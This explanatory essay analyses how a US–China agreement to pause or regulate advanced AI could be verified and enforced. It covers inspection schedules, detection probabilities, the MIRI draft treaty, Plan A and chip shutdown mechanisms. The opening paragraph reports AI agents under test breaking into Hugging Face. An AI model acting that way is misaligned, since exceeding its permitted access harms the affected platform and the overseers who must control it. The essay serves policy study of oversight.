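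The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If agents like these broke into a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government could easily mistake the accident for American sabotage. A quick explanation might prevent it from retaliating, especially if the company also shared its records. But officials could also use the channel to pass off real sabotage as an accident, so the explanation would need evidence.

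Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some guardrails were necessary but gave no details. The two also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

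| Subject | What the American side said | What China put in writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue (September) | Announced a dialogue and an incident channel | The two sides can continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said some were needed | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent said people must always be involved | Nothing about such an agreement |

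Voice of America reported that neither government mentioned the military agreement in the written statements after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how it would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. A spoken promise still has some value, because breaking it would be embarrassing. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that one switches the system on, and without a written text each side can pick the meaning it prefers.

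These promises don't limit how fast either country may automate AI research. Trump rejected global rules again at Shenzhen, and BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The chip limits could lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a careful pause. They could also convince China that it will fall further behind the longer it waits, and Powell's model predicts an attack in that situation. If the United States wants to keep the limits, it could reduce that danger by telling China what China would have to do to get them relaxed.

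## How a pause and a final decision could be made to hold

If the United States offered to relax its chip limits in return for Chinese restraint, it would need a way to check whether China was complying. China would want to be able to check American companies too. How much they would have to check would depend on how long the restraint lasted.

A short pause while delegates deliberate has to start quickly and stop the largest projects. It can leave small ones unchecked, because anyone who cheats gains little from a month of secret work. A lasting rule, whether it forbids an intelligence explosion or allows one under certain conditions, also has to cover small projects, better algorithms and countries that never joined the agreement. States need a way to revise the rule as the technology changes.

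Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would start on the first day with sites that hold the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. They would reach sites with 1,000 by day 10 and sites with 100 by day 100, but groups of 16 would take until the second year. A one-month pause could therefore cover the places where companies train frontier models, but not the many small sites.

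Some of the technology needed for a lasting rule doesn't exist yet. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to develop AI slowly under shared rules, relies on monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare (*Introducing Plan A*). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A pause would therefore depend on inspectors inside data centres, and governments would have to train them and agree on their access before any alarm was raised.

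### What inspectors can check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI requires it. Computing power also leaves traces, and because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, inspectors could follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre.

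| What inspectors check | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Who bought chips, and how many | What the owners do with them |
| Large data centres | Where most chips are, since satellites can see the buildings and power lines | What the chips are doing |
| Power use | Whether a site is busy (100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts) | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
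| Declared training runs | Whether the code, data and amount of computing match the declaration | Anything about undeclared work |
| Staff reports | Work that records and satellites miss | Projects whose staff stay silent |

Arms control offers precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories. A missile has to leave the factory by road, but a trained model can be used without leaving the building where it was trained, so inspectors at AI facilities would have to go inside.

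Countries may not let inspectors into every building. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. An agreement would probably have to focus on data centres and leave most weapons to other treaties.

### Why research is harder to see

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but testing an idea for improving one may take far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveys 28 ways to check limits on research. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers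 eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to notice.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find them. The US securities regulator already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

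These methods depend on people knowing about the project. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a secret project that used AIs as researchers would need far fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so these methods may soon become less effective. Governments could at least monitor AIs doing research more closely than human researchers without raising the same privacy objections. Scher also warns that governments with the power to monitor researchers could misuse it for political repression.

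### How often inspectors would catch a cheat

If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of detecting a breach, they would catch 20% of cheats during a one-month pause and 74% during a six-month pause, because the chance of a cheat escaping for all six months is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Using several kinds of check at once helps in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey based partly on interviews with 18 experts, groups the checks into six layers. If each layer had a 20% chance of detecting a breach and they worked independently, they would catch 74% of cheats in a single month. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because a government that hid a project well from one layer would be likely to hide it from others too.

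A longer pause also gives a country more to gain from cheating, because each month of undetected work adds to the gain. Suppose that a country caught by inspectors loses this gain and also faces a penalty. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be large enough to cancel the expected gain.

| Pause | Chance of catching a cheat | Gain if undetected | Smallest penalty that removes the incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
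| One month | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Six months, steady progress | 74% | 6 | 2.1 |
| Six months, accelerating progress | 74% | 20 | 7.1 |

If progress is steady, the longer pause is easier to enforce. It becomes harder to enforce only if six months of cheating is worth more than about 11 times as much as one month. That could easily happen if a country could build a model that does AI research by itself in six months but not in one. The example also makes enforcement look easier than it would be, because a country can't be made to forget what it learned by cheating.

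### Whether they would catch it in time

Detecting cheating is useful only if the other side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up by cheating, because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If compute doubles every six months, the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up, even though neither side's declared models have improved.

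| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Chance of detection by then, at 20% a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 93% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 85% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 72% |

If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, with a 63% chance of being detected in time. So the checks have to get faster as a pause goes on, or chips have to accumulate more slowly. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for limits on yearly chip production, which would help slow that accumulation.

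Inspectors don't need to catch most cheats to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 if its rival finds out and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That success rate might be acceptable in a fishing treaty, but it is far too high if one breach could lead to superintelligence.

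The example also assumes that the betrayed country would resume its own research. Gan finds that if racing carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would do better to keep waiting, so threatening to race would deter nobody. His numbers are illustrative, but in general, the more dangerous governments think a race would be, the more they need some other penalty for breaking the agreement.

### The MIRI draft

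Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published their draft in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. Under their proposal, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries and would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle the daily work. Its director could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

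The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Many existing models were trained with more computation than the ban allows, but their owners could keep running them. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every group of more than 16 H100 chips at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

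A limit on computing alone would weaken every year. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in four years could match one that uses 81 times as much computing today. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

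Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Inspectors have a stronger right under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let a country refuse a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. No country has ever requested such an inspection. The AI draft would be stronger if either Council member could order a fixed number of inspections of the other.

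If a country broke the rules, the Council could impose extra monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. The United States or China could block such measures against itself. But if there were credible evidence that either country was trying to build superintelligence, other members could still restrict trade with it or impose their own sanctions, with sabotage or military action as a last resort.

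The agreement would be a poor offer to countries that already complain of having no say. Countries outside it generally couldn't buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members. Joining would give them supervised access to chips but very little power. Members without a Council seat could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves. A country that disliked their changes would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips during that time.

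The draft also assumes that stopping new training will stop most progress. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they didn't think existing models could do much to advance AI research. That is much less clear now, so inspectors might have to check how people use current models as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expected checks on use to be more intrusive than checks on training, and gave this as a reason to stop early.

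### Whether the halt has an exit

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt. Researchers would need years of success in aligning AI with human aims and a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry out further development. The last two of the draft's six stages are solving these problems and then building superintelligence safely.

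But some supporters of Plan A argue that the draft lacks a good exit plan. Like Bostrom, they think safety research goes faster with capable models to work with, so the restrictions would slow the research that has to succeed before the halt can end. They also worry that the agreement would collapse before researchers finished, as similar agreements often did in war games they ran.

Defenders of the draft reply that the Council could approve further development once developers had a convincing case for its safety, and that people will be better able to write the criteria later. The draft also allows exemptions from the computing limit, which safety researchers could request. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI strong enough to help with the hardest safety problems would already be too dangerous to trust.

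The critics are right that the procedure for ending the halt is weak. The agreement has no end date, nobody has to vote on whether to lift the halt, and either Council member can keep it in place. If each review required a vote, after a public report on how far researchers had met the conditions, governments would at least have to justify waiting another three years.

### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ operations in an earlier draft treaty, but left much of the enforcement to later talks.

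| | Miotti's treaty (2023) | Scher and colleagues' draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models already above the limit | Countries must ban owning or using them | Owners may keep running them |
| Better training methods | Countries lower the limit over time | Countries also restrict the research |
| Inspections | Countries agree on the details later | Inspectors work at declared sites and can visit suspected ones |
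| Review | At least once a year | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | 12 months' notice, and loss of larger groups of chips |
| Who can lift the limit | A future international agency, given compelling evidence of safety | The United States and China together |

Miotti's treaty would take effect after only two countries had ratified it, so two countries with no frontier models could bring it into force without affecting any. Its computing limit is also outdated. Taken literally, the ban on using models above that limit would now cover nearly every leading AI model. Reviewing the limit yearly was a good idea, though. The MIRI draft schedules conferences only every three years. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given ability will fall 27-fold between conferences, leaving the draft's technical body to make most of the important adjustments.

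### Keeping permission to its terms

States that decided to proceed would need many of the same checks, because they would be allowing some development and forbidding the rest. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project sets out as a scenario in *AI 2040*, shows how this might work. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

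Each country would put its chips in data centres that the other could audit. Companies would keep training and selling models below a shared ceiling on capability, and both governments would raise the ceiling at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level for safety research.

The plan's developers estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In a country with ten million chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a very large data centre. The developers calculate that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* says they remain substantially uncertain about secret projects.

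A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how to make chip use visible but contains no decision procedures. Somebody has to judge whether a discrepancy in the records is a clerical error or a secret project, and whether the ceiling should rise.

Permission that expires would settle part of this. States could, for example, let AI lead up to half of each company's research for six months. Evaluators would report in month four, and the convention would vote on renewal in month five. If it didn't renew the permission, companies would return to the previous limit. In Gan's model the time to respond keeps shrinking, so reviews should become more frequent.

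States would also need the power to stop the work before a permission expired. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, and an agreement to proceed could include the same power. But a company that had laid off most of its researchers and relied on a new model for its security might be unable to switch that model off safely. A permission could therefore require companies to keep older models available and to employ enough people to work without the new one.

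Penalties have to be larger when cheating is less likely to be detected. If a company expected to gain $10 billion from a month of cheating and inspectors had a 20% chance of detecting it, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion. Few companies could pay that. Losing access to chips would be a more practical penalty, and prison sentences might deter the people whose help a company needs. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

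Joint development, as in MacAskill's plan, would make some cheating harder because staff from several countries would work on the same models. The partners would still have to check that nobody was running a second project at home.

### When one state has pulled far ahead

None of these penalties would work against a state that no longer needed anything from the others. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council, and each could block a ruling under the MIRI draft. Sanctions failed to stop even North Korea, a poor and isolated country, from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state with superintelligence might be able to replace imports and defend itself against sabotage, in which case its rivals couldn't make it return to the agreement.

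Ordinary political changes can end an agreement too. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation over tensions about Ukraine. The AI agreement would be most vulnerable to breaking down this way when one country expected to pull ahead soon.

Other countries would therefore need guarantees that would still work after a government decided to break its promise. Scher and colleagues mention three options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. They could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running.

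Regular approval has an advantage over a switch because the chips stop if the other countries do nothing. With a switch, somebody has to decide to use it during a crisis, perhaps under threat. But a country could withhold approval to win an unrelated trade dispute. If chips needed approval from any two of three countries, no country alone could shut them down or keep them running.

States would have to put these guarantees in place before they let AI take over AI research, while the front-runner still depended on chips it couldn't quickly replace. The same goes for the inspectors' access, the power to stop and any share of the benefits promised to other countries. If the front-runner refused them at that stage, the others would have good reason not to trust its later promises.

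An agreement may be needed before secure chip controls are ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and think that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two. Todd extrapolates that Claude will be close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the first agreement would have to rely on measures that don't need new chips, such as stationing inspectors in data centres, moving some chips abroad and limiting chip production.
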